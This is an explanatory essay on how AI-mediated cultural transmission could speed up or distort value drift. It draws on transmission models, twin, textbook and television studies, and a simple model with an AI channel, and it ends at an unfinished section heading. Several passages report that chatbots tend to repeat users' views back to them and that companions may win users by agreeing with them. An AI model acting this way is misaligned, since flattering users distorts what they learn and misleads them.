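# How AI-Mediated Cultural Transmission Could Speed Up or Distort Drift in Human Values

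## How values pass between generations, and what drift means

People take most of their values from other people. They also pick up norms, beliefs and skills this way, through imitation, instruction, stories and correction, and researchers call the process cultural transmission. Copying is rarely exact, and over enough generations, small differences between what parents value and what their children take up can add up to a large change in what a society cares about. AI systems now tutor children, keep people company and sort or rewrite much of what people say to one another, so people now learn from them too. Nobody has yet observed how this affects values over a generation. The direct evidence covers periods of minutes to months, and claims about longer periods rest on mathematical models and research on transmission between humans.

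### Parents, friends, school and the screen

A ten-year-old boy learns how far to defer to his elders from several people. His mother hushes him when he talks over his grandfather, which is vertical transmission, from parent to child. His friends look down on boys who do whatever their grandfathers tell them, and what he picks up from them is horizontal transmission, from peers. His teacher expects the class to stand when an adult walks in, while a television presenter he watches in the evening gets laughs by contradicting old men. Their influence is oblique transmission, because they belong to the older generation but aren't his parents.

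The Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman began modeling these routes mathematically in 1973. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted the work, and they wanted to know how much of the similarity between relatives could come from culture. In their first model, people learned from both a parent and random members of the group, and the amount of variety in the population depended on the balance between these two kinds of learning.

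That balance differs even between neighbours. In *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, Bira, Hewlett and Hagen (2026) followed 59 children in southern Ethiopia for two hours each and noted each time a child learned something. About half were Nyangatom, herders who rank their generations and for whom respect for elders is paramount. The rest were Koygu, who think of themselves as hunters and prize equality and personal autonomy. Nyangatom children learned more from parents and other adults, while Koygu children learned more from other children, most clearly in middle childhood. Children in the society that prizes deference therefore learned more from the people they are expected to defer to, which presumably helps the value last, though two communities are too few to establish that. Nyangatom adults also teach gestures of respect explicitly and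 correct mistakes on the spot. Even so, children initiated most of the learning from adults that the researchers saw.

In *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of oblique transmission with opposite effects. When a whole community of like-minded adults influences one child, the usual result is uniformity and a long-lived tradition. Values can change quickly when one teacher or celebrity reaches many children, because the next celebrity may hold different ones. A chatbot that millions of people consult is an extreme case of this one-to-many transmission. Younger people also influence older ones. Tamariz and colleagues cite daughters who nudged their parents towards greener shopping and adolescents who changed their parents' attitudes to immigrants.

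All this makes transmission hard to detect. If the boy at twenty is as deferential as his father, his father may have taught him, but the two also share genes, live in the same town and watch the same programmes. He may also resemble his friends because he chose people who were already like him. Tamariz and colleagues, who surveyed 1,905 Australian students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends, therefore warn against treating similarity as proof of transmission. Anyone who finds that heavy users of a chatbot share its leanings will face the same problem.

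The boy also does not copy deference exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) collects the objections to treating ideas as self-copying units. A belief often comes from several people at once, learners rebuild what they see out of what they already know, and ideas are connected to other ideas. A belief in God, for instance, brings beliefs about forgiveness and retribution with it. Most researchers in the field have given up on copied units and instead study how common each variant is from one generation to the next. The connections between ideas still matter because what a person learns early filters what comes later, so a boy who absorbed deference at four will hear the television presenter differently from one who did not. Jansson's *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) puts this filtering at the centre of cultural change.

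### A value is more general than an attitude

"Respect for elders" can refer to a value, a norm, an attitude or a taste, and each can change separately. A value is a lasting, general standard by which a person judges what matters. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values from norms and attitudes by their scope. Values apply across situations, while norms and attitudes usually concern a specific action, object or situation. If a boy thinks old people deserve a hearing at home, at work and in politics, he holds a value. The rule that people stand when an old man enters is a norm. The boy's opinion that pensions are too high is an attitude. His fondness for his grandfather's records is a taste, since he would not think less of anyone who did not share it.

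In China, families still pass on filial piety in everyday life, and society still expects the young to respect the old, according to *How negative parenting relates to adolescents’ perceptions of older adults*. Yet recent surveys have found more and more adolescents who see old people as rigid, less competent and a burden. Their attitudes have changed, but surveys of attitudes cannot show whether the underlying value has changed too.

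Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, holds that people's values differ mostly in their order of importance. Almost everyone thinks respect and independence are both good. His scheme places tradition and conformity opposite self-direction and stimulation, and an act that serves one side tends to work against the other. A change in values will therefore usually look like a change in ranking rather than the loss of a value. A boy may still believe that elders deserve respect after independence has become more important to him, and nobody will notice the change until the two conflict, for example over whom he marries.

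Schwartz built his value scale on this idea. Respondents rate how important 56 specific values are as "guiding principles in your life", and the ratings yield scores on ten basic values such as power, benevolence and security. Conformity, another of the ten, includes the item "Honoring parents and elders". The World Values Survey asks about a wider range of topics and relies less on theory. Since 1981 its teams have put a common questionnaire to national samples in over 90 countries, on topics including religion, gender equality, democracy and well-being, according to *World Values Survey*, a data guide from the European University Institute. The eighth wave of interviews is the first to fall entirely within the years of mass chatbot use. It was planned for 2024 to 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*.

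Many survey questions blur the line between values and attitudes, so a change in attitudes can look like drift in values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the example of a well-known four-item test that sorts people into "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, and "postmaterialists", who put freedom and self-expression first. When researchers replaced one item, "fighting rising prices", with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially. The prices item produces more materialists when inflation is high, and the jobs item does so when unemployment is high. A country's values could therefore seem to change because inflation rose.

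### What counts as drift

Value drift is cumulative change in a population's distribution of values away from a stated baseline, whatever the cause. British opinion on what children should learn at home is an example, with 1990 as the baseline. UK Values' *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* reports that between 1990 and 2022, the share of people who thought imagination especially important rose from 18% to 37%. Hard work rose from 29% to 48% and independence from 43% to 53%. All generations came to value obedience much less, while views on good manners and tolerance hardly changed. Chatbots had almost nothing to do with these changes, so a claim that AI speeds up drift needs a comparison with the pace at which values were already changing.

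Two kinds of process can produce drift. Random drift comes from chance in who copies whom and how accurately. Directed change has a systematic cause, such as selection, persuasion, argument or new circumstances. Billiard and Alvergne point out in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (2017) that early writers on "cultural drift" confused the two. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman separated the two in 1981 using a model from population genetics, in which each member of the new generation draws its cultural parents at random from the old one. They showed that when innovation is rare and selection is weak, the change from one generation to the next is approximately the sum of a directed part and a random part.

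A simple version of the model shows how chance alone can eliminate a value. Suppose a village has 20 adults, two of whom strongly value deference to elders, and each of 20 children copies one adult at random. The chance that no child copies either of the two is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In a town of 200 adults and 200 children, where a tenth of the adults again hold the value, the chance is below one in a billion. More generally, if a share *p* of the adults hold a value and *N* children each copy one adult at random, the share among the children will typically differ from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). That is 6.7 percentage points in the village and 2.1 in the town.

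The number of separate acts of copying protects the town more than the number of inhabitants does. If all 200 children copied one randomly chosen adult, the value would vanish nine times out of ten. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* makes the general point that when a few people have outsized influence, the effective size of the population shrinks, and even harmful variants can become more common by luck.

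The village that loses deference because the only two people who believed in it happened to have no pupils has undergone random drift. Nobody rejected the value, and it would still be there if some of the children had happened to learn from either of those two.

Suppose instead that the villagers argue for years about whether old men should decide whom the young marry, and most conclude that the old men should not. Deference falls by as much as before, so against the same baseline there is as much value drift. But this is directed change, because the arguments moved opinion in one direction, and a second village with the same people and arguments would probably have changed the same way. Researchers who surveyed the villagers only at the start and end could not distinguish this village from the unlucky one.

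A third village stops deferring to its elders without arguing about it. Elders used to know where the pasture was, but asking them stopped being useful once the young took wage jobs in town. This change is also directed. Schwartz describes people's priorities as partly an adaptation to the opportunities and barriers around them, so a lasting change of circumstances should shift them. This case is also the easiest to misread, because a value guides action only when a situation makes it relevant. The young may consult their elders less and still rank respect for them as high as ever. Evidence of drift would have to come from that ranking, since behaviour alone is not enough.

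Even after a change has happened, its cause can be hard to identify from real data. Archaeologists have tried to do this with pottery by comparing the variety of decoration on excavated pots with the variety that random copying would produce. Billiard and Alvergne report that one team found pots from western Germany, about seven thousand years old, compatible with random copying, while another team used different statistics on the same pots and found a preference for novelty. A later, stricter test rejected random copying. Pots survive in large numbers, but for most values there are only a few decades of survey answers.

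"Drift" often has a narrower meaning in evolutionary work, where it refers only to the random part of change. The economist Robin Hanson also uses "cultural drift" more narrowly, for change that selection does not check. With the broad sense, researchers can establish that values have drifted before settling why, or whether the drift is bad.

### How a chatbot gets its dispositions

Parents acquired their values much as their children will, but a chatbot acquires its leanings differently. We can describe how without deciding whether it "really" has values.

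Developers first train a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, to predict the next word across an enormous body of human text. The trained model reproduces the associations in that text, including ones that nobody chose. For example, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues note in *Machine culture* (2023) that many models associate nurses and doctors with particular genders. Models also reproduce which opinions tend to go together, and Jansson credits part of their success to this.

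The developer then tunes the model. In one common method, people judge sample replies, and the developer trains the model further to give the kind they prefer. In another, the developer writes a set of principles, often called a constitution, and trains the model to follow them. Tuning can overshoot. Brinkmann and colleagues mention chatbots whose training on human feedback left them expressing stronger political views than the organisations deploying them had intended.

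The last influence is the context, meaning the instructions and messages the model is given before it replies. Training on human text was enough to make models tend to repeat a user's stated views back to them. Suppose the boy, now seventeen, asks a chatbot whether he must take the job his grandfather has picked for him. The answer will depend on how millions of pages of text treat such quarrels, on what the raters or the people who wrote the constitution preferred, and on whether he began by complaining about his grandfather or by explaining that his family is devout. His cousin might get different advice from the same product on the same afternoon, whereas a grandmother's views are generally steadier.

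### Machine culture

Brinkmann and colleagues offer the most widely used scheme for describing where AI enters cultural transmission. They call culture that machines mediate or generate "machine culture", and they sort its effects under the three properties that any evolutionary process needs. Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population, transmission is the passage of those traits between individuals by social learning, and selection is the process by which some traits become more common because more people adopt them. Earlier technologies mostly changed one of these at a time. Brinkmann and colleagues give the printing press as an example of a change in transmission and gunpowder from China as an example of a change in variation, and they argue that AI changes all three together.

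The paper's best evidence concerns variation and comes from the board game Go. Judged by a strong Go program, professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and the quality of human play rose sharply. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and also began to play moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had made. For transmission and selection, the paper relies more on argument, and its summary table is labelled "tentative conjectures". Chatbots might preserve documented knowledge more faithfully and so reduce random loss, but they might also erode the culture of communities that have left little text to train on. There is some observational evidence on selection. When Twitter began to recommend accounts to follow, the accounts that were already popular gained the most.

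An AI tutor is mainly a means of transmission. Because it does the work of a schoolteacher, it is an oblique source, but one system can teach in a great many classrooms at once.

An AI companion seems more like a friend, and so like a horizontal source, but what it passes on depends at least as much on selection. People choose among machines as well as learning from them, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also stresses this second selection process. A companion that tells the boy he is wrong about his grandfather may lose him to one that agrees. Brinkmann and colleagues expect human feedback to create this pressure to please. If they are right, a companion would mostly repeat a user's own leanings, perhaps a little more strongly.

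The media intermediary stands between two people who are sources of values, but it need not be a source itself. When it ranks posts or suggests whom to follow, it affects selection, as when the boy sees the comedian but never the village elder. When it summarises or rewrites, it affects transmission. For example, his grandmother sends a long message full of courtesies and one reproach, and his phone condenses it to "Grandma asks if you are coming on Sunday", removing the part that carried the value, possibly without either of them noticing.

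*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tracked machine influence through 30 laboratory populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. All later players were human, and they did not know which of their demonstrators were machines. Strategies that the machines discovered spread to the humans and stayed in use after the machines had gone, which is good evidence that a machine's contribution can outlast its presence. But the players were learning a skill, and better strategies earned higher scores. The experiment leaves open whether a machine's bias on a question such as deference to elders would survive four generations of humans who can see no payoff either way.

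In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe language models as both reflecting and shaping culture. Researchers use the models to measure what a population thinks, while companies build them into products that change what it thinks. They argue that as the models get better at measuring a culture's current state, they become worse at predicting how it will change.

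Brinkmann and colleagues decline to predict a direction. They expect variety to fall if a few companies' models come to dominate, which could end in lock-in, where one set of values is dominant and very hard to dislodge. If every user instead gets a personal model that echoes their own outlook, Brinkmann and colleagues foresee something closer to the Tower of Babel, where people no longer share enough of a picture of the world to argue about it.

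## How strongly parents, peers, schools and media shape values

Whether AI leaves people with one outlook or thousands depends partly on how much any single source can change a person's values. A source's channel weight is the share of a learner's resulting value that comes from that source. Nobody can yet quantify this weight for a chatbot used throughout childhood. Research on families, classrooms and television gives some idea of what would count as a large weight, and most of the estimates are modest.

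### Parents and their grown children

Germany's Socio-Economic Panel interviews every adult in a household separately and keeps interviewing the children after they move out. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2008) used this survey to find 3,751 children, 25 years old on average, whose parents had both answered the same questions about taking risks or trusting people. For risk, people rated their willingness from 0, "completely unwilling", to 10. The trust score combined three statements, such as whether one can generally trust people. Neither measure is quite a value in Schwartz's sense, because willingness to take risks is a preference and trust is largely a belief about others. But people's answers to the risk question did predict their behaviour in a separate experiment, in which 450 Germans could gamble for real money.

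A child whose mother was one standard deviation more willing to take risks was about 0.16 standard deviations more willing too, and the figure for fathers was about the same. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread; roughly two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) If both parents were one standard deviation more willing, the child was about 0.32 standard deviations more willing, about the same difference as being 15 years younger. Mothers mattered more than fathers for trust. The prevailing attitude in the region also had an influence, even after the researchers accounted for the parents' attitudes.

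Family members may have given similar answers because they filled in the forms together, so Dohmen and colleagues reran the analysis on the 40% of children who no longer lived with their parents. They found the same similarity in trust and a somewhat weaker one in attitudes to risk. The resemblance also extended to specific kinds of risk. Parents who were more cautious with money than when driving tended to have children who were too.

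Although the slope for both parents combined is 0.32, their answers explain only about 8% of the differences between children. Each parent's slope is 0.16 when both parents' answers are included, but it rises to roughly 0.24 when one parent's answer is used alone, because couples resemble each other. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.24 for each parent and adding the results gives about 8%. The other 92% comes from other influences or is noise in the answers.

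Parents and children resemble each other no more closely on Schwartz's values, at least when the children are young. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, collected ratings of eight of the ten basic values from German twins aged 7 to 11 and their parents. Most correlations between a parent and a child fell between 0.05 and 0.2.

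Some studies report much closer matches because they compare a daughter's whole ranking of values with her mother's. A good deal of that similarity does not come from the mother's teaching. In the German sample, both generations put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, so a girl's ranking would roughly resemble that of any woman, related or not. *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures* makes the more general point that mainstream culture produces an average similarity even between unrelated people.

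### What twins add

Parents and children may also hold similar values because they share genes, so similarity alone is weak evidence of parental influence. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds grow up in the same home at the same age, so if the home made twins alike, fraternal twins should resemble each other about as much as identical twins do.

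A twin study by Kandler and colleagues estimated that parents' own conformity had no effect, through upbringing, on how much their children valued conformity. The study covered 399 complete twin pairs, and the correlation for conformity was 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins of the same sex. Doubling the gap, the usual rough method, suggests that genes account for about 36% of the differences between children. The full model also uses the parents' answers to separate what parents pass on through genes from what they pass on through upbringing. It attributes 27% of the differences in conformity to genes, 11% to surroundings that the twins shared for reasons unrelated to their parents' values, and the remaining 62% to experiences the twins did not share, together with measurement error.

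Across all eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences on average and parents' values acting through upbringing for about 1%. Other research is consistent with this. Knafo and Spinath studied 271 German pairs of the same ages in an earlier paper, *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*. They estimated heritability, the share of differences associated with genes, at 34% for conservation against openness to change and 49% for concern for others against self-interest. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of every published twin study of values, found significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7% and generally weaker effects of the shared family environment. Because the estimates vary so widely, it's probably safer to rely less on any one figure than on the general finding that genes have more influence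 than the shared family environment.

The 1% makes parents' influence look smaller than it is, because it is a share of variance, which comes from squaring a slope. For benevolence, Kandler and colleagues estimate that a mother one standard deviation above average raises her child's score by 0.10 standard deviations through upbringing alone, and 0.10 squared is 1%. The comparable slope for risk attitudes was 0.16, but that figure includes genetic influence, so the two German studies' results are closer than they seem.

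The method can also misclassify the effects of parenting. If a strict father makes one twin obedient and the other rebellious, his influence counts as experience the twins did not share. If an easygoing child draws gentler treatment from her parents and becomes kinder as a result, the model may count part of that as genes. Dohmen and colleagues found that firstborns' risk attitudes were slightly closer to their parents' than those of later children were. Since every full sibling gets half of his or her genes from each parent, this is a hint that something besides genes contributes to the resemblance. In the 2012 version of their paper, they conclude that socialisation is important in the transmission of attitudes, because several features of parents and family structure strengthen that transmission.

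Twin studies also have a more basic limit, which matters more for the study of drift. They explain why children differ from one another, but not why the average is what it is. If every parent in Germany taught kindness equally well, a twin study would find no effect of upbringing on kindness. It would likewise miss the effect of an AI tutor that shifted the values of every child in a country by the same amount in the same direction, even though the country's values had changed.

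### Friends and roommates

Kandler and colleagues suspect that peers explain some of what parents do not. Twins often have friends in common, which could account for part of the 7% of differences that came, on average, from surroundings they shared for other reasons, while friends they did not share could account for part of the much larger remainder. This is a guess because nobody asked the twins about their friends.

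People tend to choose like-minded friends, which makes it hard to tell how much friends influence each other's politics. In *College Roommates Have a Modest but Significant Influence on Each Other's Political Ideology*, Strother, Piston and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by comparing students whom a university had assigned to live together. Over time, students' politics moved towards those of their roommates, and the effect was strongest among conservatives. But the researchers found little sign that students as a whole became more liberal.

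Political ideology is a looser concept than a value, and roommates have closer contact than most friends do. The pattern is still informative, because the roommates grew more alike while their average ideology barely changed. Peers who influence each other can reduce the differences within a group without shifting the group as a whole. A companion chatbot would be an unusual peer if its own leanings stayed fixed while it talked to millions of people, because only the person in each pair would change.

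### A new politics textbook

Schools can push a whole generation's values in the same direction, and the Chinese government tried to do this with a new high school politics course. It introduced the course province by province between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of giving students "a correct worldview". In each province, students who entered high school the autumn before the change studied the old textbook for three years, while those who entered the next autumn studied the new one.

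Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had started high school between 2006 and 2009 for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). Because provinces switched textbooks in different years, they could compare students who had the old and new versions while allowing for lasting differences between provinces and for anything that affected a whole year group nationwide. About 94% of the students picked out the cover of the textbook they should have had, so the rollout had gone largely as planned.

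The new course moved views of how officials govern, of Chinese democracy and of free markets by about 10 to 20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. Trust in local officials rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who held a view after exposure among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all outcomes was 8%, which would add four students in a class of 100 where half would have held the view anyway. They compare this with an estimate of 3 to 8% for the effect of Fox News on American voters.

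The effect seems to have lasted at least a few years. Among the university students surveyed, those who had finished the new course earlier differed from the old-course students about as much as those who had finished it more recently. Students could read different accounts online and knew that the Party had a hand in their textbooks, so the course did not succeed simply by keeping other views out.

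The course fell short on other aims. It had no clear effect on national identity or attitudes to ethnic minorities. Views on protecting the environment moved slightly in the unintended direction, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Students on the new course trusted officials more, but not banks, charities or people in general. The course therefore changed opinions about particular institutions without changing general trust. This fits the distinction between attitudes and values, although a single reform doesn't show that schools can't change values.

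Part of the change may also have come from learning facts. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students taught from the new one knew more about village elections. A student who calls China more democratic after learning that it holds elections has partly updated a factual belief. Peking University students are also unusual. They had mastered the textbook better than most, which might enlarge the effect, but they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which might shrink it.

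### Soap operas and cable television

Television is the nearest precedent for one source reaching millions of homes. Brazil's dominant network, Rede Globo, had an effective monopoly on producing the country's soap operas, or *novelas*, which showed families much smaller than real Brazilian ones. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used the fact that Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, and found that women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children.

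La Ferrara and colleagues' 2008 working paper used census data covering 1970 to 1991. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later years of fertility, which suggests that women were deciding to stop having children rather than delaying their first. The researchers found no sign that Globo had arrived first in places that were already changing. The names parents gave their children and the content of the programmes also suggested that the effect came from the *novelas* themselves rather than from television in general.

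Having fewer children is behaviour, however, and a woman can stop at three without caring any less about family. The Indian study, *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009), comes closer to measuring values because it asked people what they thought. It surveyed the same 2,700 households in 180 villages over three years, during which 21 of the villages got cable for the first time. Within a year of cable arriving, women became less likely to find it acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. They also reported having more say in their own lives.

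Such speed surprised people who study Indian villages, and two of them, Iversen and Palmer-Jones, reanalysed the data in *All You Need is Cable TV?* (2018). They could reproduce most of the original results with the original data and code, but the finding on violence was fragile. The index combined answers about six situations in which a beating might be acceptable, and answers about three of them did not change with cable. The answers that changed most were about a situation the published article described as a wife's family failing to provide the expected jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money. Without that item, the effect shrank and became only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, the effect disappeared.

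They also found essentially no effect of cable on the status of women without schooling, who made up 54% of the sample. In Brazil, poorer women had responded most, so the two studies differ on which women television influences. Only 21 villages in the Indian study changed cable status, too few to detect small effects reliably, and a significant result from such a study is more likely than usual to be a fluke. The evidence still favours some effect of cable on women's sense of autonomy, the result that held up best, but it doesn't support the idea that a new medium can overturn deep values in a year.

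### Do adults keep the values they grew up with?

The television studies found change in adult women, while the textbook study covered people in their late teens. Sociologists disagree about whether change in youth or in adulthood matters more. Some think people mostly keep the dispositions they form when young, so a society changes as younger people replace those who die. Others think people keep updating their dispositions throughout life in response to new information and circumstances.

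Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested whether people change their views or hold settled views that their answers vary around. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed some people three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. A woman might say in 2006 that divorce should be harder to get and in 2008 that it should be easier. If she has changed her mind, her 2008 answer should be the better predictor of her 2010 answer, and her 2006 answer should add nothing. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the 2006 and 2008 answers should predict the 2010 one equally well.

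They ran this test on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results were mixed but fitted settled dispositions better than updating. Most changes between interviews were short-lived or measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and more common in public behaviour and on prominent issues than in private attitudes.

Two trends in Britain are reasons not to treat the question as settled. The share of British adults who want children to learn imagination has doubled since 1990, but even that is on average little more than two percentage points every four years. A short panel study could easily miss so slow a change, because people's answers vary between surveys anyway. Support for obedience also fell within every generation, which the replacement of older people by younger ones cannot explain.

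Adults may also look settled because their surroundings are. A man who has the same wife, job, newspaper and friends at fifty as he had at forty-six gets few new reasons to change, even if he would respond to them. An AI system that he consults every day would be a new source of such reasons, and the American interviews ended years before anyone could have had one. Kiley and Vaisey measured how much adults changed in ordinary conditions, which does not establish how much they could change.

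How fast AI could shift a population depends heavily on whether adults' values still change. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system moves everyone it influences by 0.2 standard deviations, about the upper end of the Chinese textbook's effect. If adults' values are settled, the system changes only people who grow up with it. Adult life lasts around 60 years, so after a decade about a sixth of adults would have grown up with the system, and the adult average would have moved by roughly 0.03 standard deviations. If adults update as readily as children, the average could move the full 0.2 within a few years.

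On the first assumption, AI tutors and the companions that teenagers talk to matter most. Their effect would build slowly and be hard to undo, because people would carry it through life. On the second, the systems that adults use at work and for news matter just as much, and the change might reverse more easily once those systems changed. Kiley and Vaisey's findings support starting with the young, but they allow for faster change among adults on widely debated issues. On either assumption, adults also matter because they decide which AI systems their children use.

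### Comparing the routes

The main results look like this side by side.

| Route | Study | What the researchers measured | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Dohmen and colleagues | Willingness to take risks | 0.32 standard deviations if both parents are one higher; includes genes |
| Parents | Kandler and colleagues | Eight basic values at ages 7 to 11 | About 1% of the differences between children; genes removed |
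| Peers | Strother and colleagues | Political ideology | A modest move towards the roommate |
| School | Cantoni and colleagues | Political and economic attitudes | 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for the average student |
| Television, Brazil | La Ferrara and colleagues | Number of children | Fewer births, mainly among poorer women |
| Television, India | Jensen and Oster | Women's attitudes and autonomy | Less acceptance of beating, though Iversen and Palmer-Jones found this fragile |

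The figures in the last column can't be used to rank parents above schools, because they measure different things. The 0.32 for parents compares children from different families and measures how far a child tends to follow a parent who is unusual. The 0.1 to 0.2 for the textbook compares whole groups of students and measures how far the average moved. Parents could strongly influence their own children without changing the national average, because the effects of bold and timid families would cancel out, while a textbook with a weaker influence on each student could still shift that average.

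The studies also differ in how much exposure they cover. The parental figures reflect a whole childhood, the textbook study three years of compulsory lessons ending in an exam, and the Indian cable study a year or less of ordinary programming. Dividing each effect by hours of exposure wouldn't help much, because nobody knows whether the tenth year adds as much as the first. Only the twin study measured values in Schwartz's sense. The others measured attitudes, beliefs or behaviour, which probably change more easily.

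The textbook is the closest comparison for a claim about AI and drift, because it gave everyone in a year group the same content. An AI tutor that moved a generation's political attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations would have matched the effect of a course that the powerful Chinese state designed to change them and required every student to take. Experiments with chatbots can show whether a conversation shifts an attitude by that much for minutes or months. The Chinese students still showed the effect at university, but that was several years before most of them would have children to pass it on to.

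## Transmission fidelity when one AI teaches many people

The Chinese politics textbook could shift the views of a whole year group because every student in it read the same pages. A popular AI tutor would have the same advantage. Mathematical models of many people learning from one source long predate chatbots. In their 1981 book *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that the route by which people learn affects both how fast a population changes and how varied it stays. Later researchers worked with the rule of thumb that a culture changes slowly and keeps its variety when parents teach their own children, because each family carries on its own habits. They expected faster change, and people who end up alike, when one teacher instructs everybody.

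### One teacher for a whole band

Feldman later re-examined this rule, and only part of it held up. *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models* (Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman, 2011) models a band of 25 people who each hold one of two variants of a trait. A child is born and copies someone, and then one of the others dies at random. In the baseline case, the child copies a random member of the band. Copying a parent gives the same results, provided all parents have equally large families. In the teacher case, every newborn copies the same person until that person dies and a random survivor becomes the teacher.

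When a new variant eventually replaces the old one, the change takes 24 generations on average with random copying and four or five with a teacher. In a community of 125 people, it takes 124 generations with random copying and six or seven with a teacher. So the rule holds for how quickly a successful change spreads.

Making one member of a 25-person band the teacher does not change how often new variants take over if everyone is equally inventive. Most new variants die out. With random copying, each has a 4% chance of taking over. With a teacher, the chance is 52% for the teacher's variants and 2% for anyone else's. If each person comes up with one new variant, the expected number of takeovers is 25 × 0.04 = 1 with random copying and 0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1 with a teacher. The teacher supplies about half of the lasting changes. The long-run rate rises only if the teacher is more inventive than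 other people, and it would roughly halve if the teacher never came up with anything new.

An AI could be either kind of teacher. Developers replace their models often, and each new version may have slightly different leanings, which would make the AI an inventive teacher. If a developer kept its models' leanings the same for decades, the AI would be an uninventive one. Unlike the teacher's successor, who comes from the band, an AI's successor comes from a company, so the comparison isn't exact.

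The rule's claim about uniformity does hold. When Aoki and colleagues added repeated innovation and imperfect copying, people who had learned from one teacher shared a large proportion of their traits, unless they copied the teacher badly. In the simulations in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, learning from the older generation also made a population more homogeneous when learners and elders interacted often.

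All this assumes that people find every variant equally easy to keep, an assumption that Seki and Ihara (2012) dropped in *The Rate of Cultural Change in One-to-Many Social Transmission When Cultural Variants*. When new variants were on average easier to keep than the old ones, each had a 22.5% chance of taking over a band of 25 if people copied one another, but only 5.7% if they all copied a teacher. When new variants were harder to keep, the chances were 2.4% if people copied one another and 2.9% if they copied a teacher. A band with a single teacher is therefore worse at sorting the variants that suit it from those that do not, because so much depends on what the teacher happens to hold. If a shared AI worked like this, values that served people well would be harder to spread, and values that served them badly would be slightly more likely to take hold.

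### Adding an AI to the family

In these models, a person either has a variant or doesn't, but a value such as respect for elders is held to varying degrees. *Models for cultural inheritance. I. Group mean and within group variation* (Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, 1973) provides a better starting point, with a model in which people learn from both a parent and the group. In a passage quoted in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers* (Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues, 2024), Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman say the group's main effect is to stabilise the variation within the group and quickly establish a typical value.

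An AI can join this model as a further source. The result is a simple illustration, and its weights are invented, so the numbers that follow are not forecasts. Each child's value is a weighted sum:

child's value = *h* × parent's value + *k* × population average + *a* × *m* + noise

Here *m* is the AI's position, and *h*, *k* and *a* are the channel weights of the parent, the wider society and the AI. The weights add up to 1. The noise is everything else that happens to the child, and it averages to zero across the population.

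On a scale of deference to elders where the population average is 0 and one standard deviation is 1, a mother who is more deferential than most might score +1 and the AI −1. With *h* = 0.5, *k* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.1, her son's expected score is 0.5 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the AI's weight went to the wider society instead, his expected score would be 0.5, a difference too small to notice in one family.

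Across a whole population it is easier to see. The parents' scores average out to the population average and the noise cancels, which leaves

new average = (1 − *a*) × old average + *a* × *m*

The gap between people and the AI is therefore multiplied by (1 − *a*) in every generation. If *a* is 0.1, 59% of the gap remains after five generations (0.9⁵). If *a* is 0.3, 17% remains (0.7⁵). Halving the gap would take nearly seven generations in the first case and about two in the second.

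It is hard to believe that any AI would keep the same leanings for seven generations, or about two hundred years. The first generation's shift, which is *a* times the gap, is probably a better guide to what people now alive will see. But measuring that shift alone isn't enough to determine either *a* or the gap. The Chinese textbook moved students by up to 0.2 standard deviations, which could mean a weight of 0.1 on a position two standard deviations away or a weight of 0.2 on a position one standard deviation away. The consequences would differ over several generations, because the population would stop at different places.

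The arithmetic is the same for a yes-or-no trait. *Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2008) describes a baseline version of Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's work in which a child takes the parent's trait with some probability and otherwise copies a random member of the population. If both kinds of parent are equally likely to pass on their trait, the shares of people with and without it stay the same. If each child instead has a 0.1 probability of copying a shared AI, and the AI does not promote deferring to elders, the share of people who believe in it falls from 80% to 72% after one generation and to 47% after five.

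### How much variety survives

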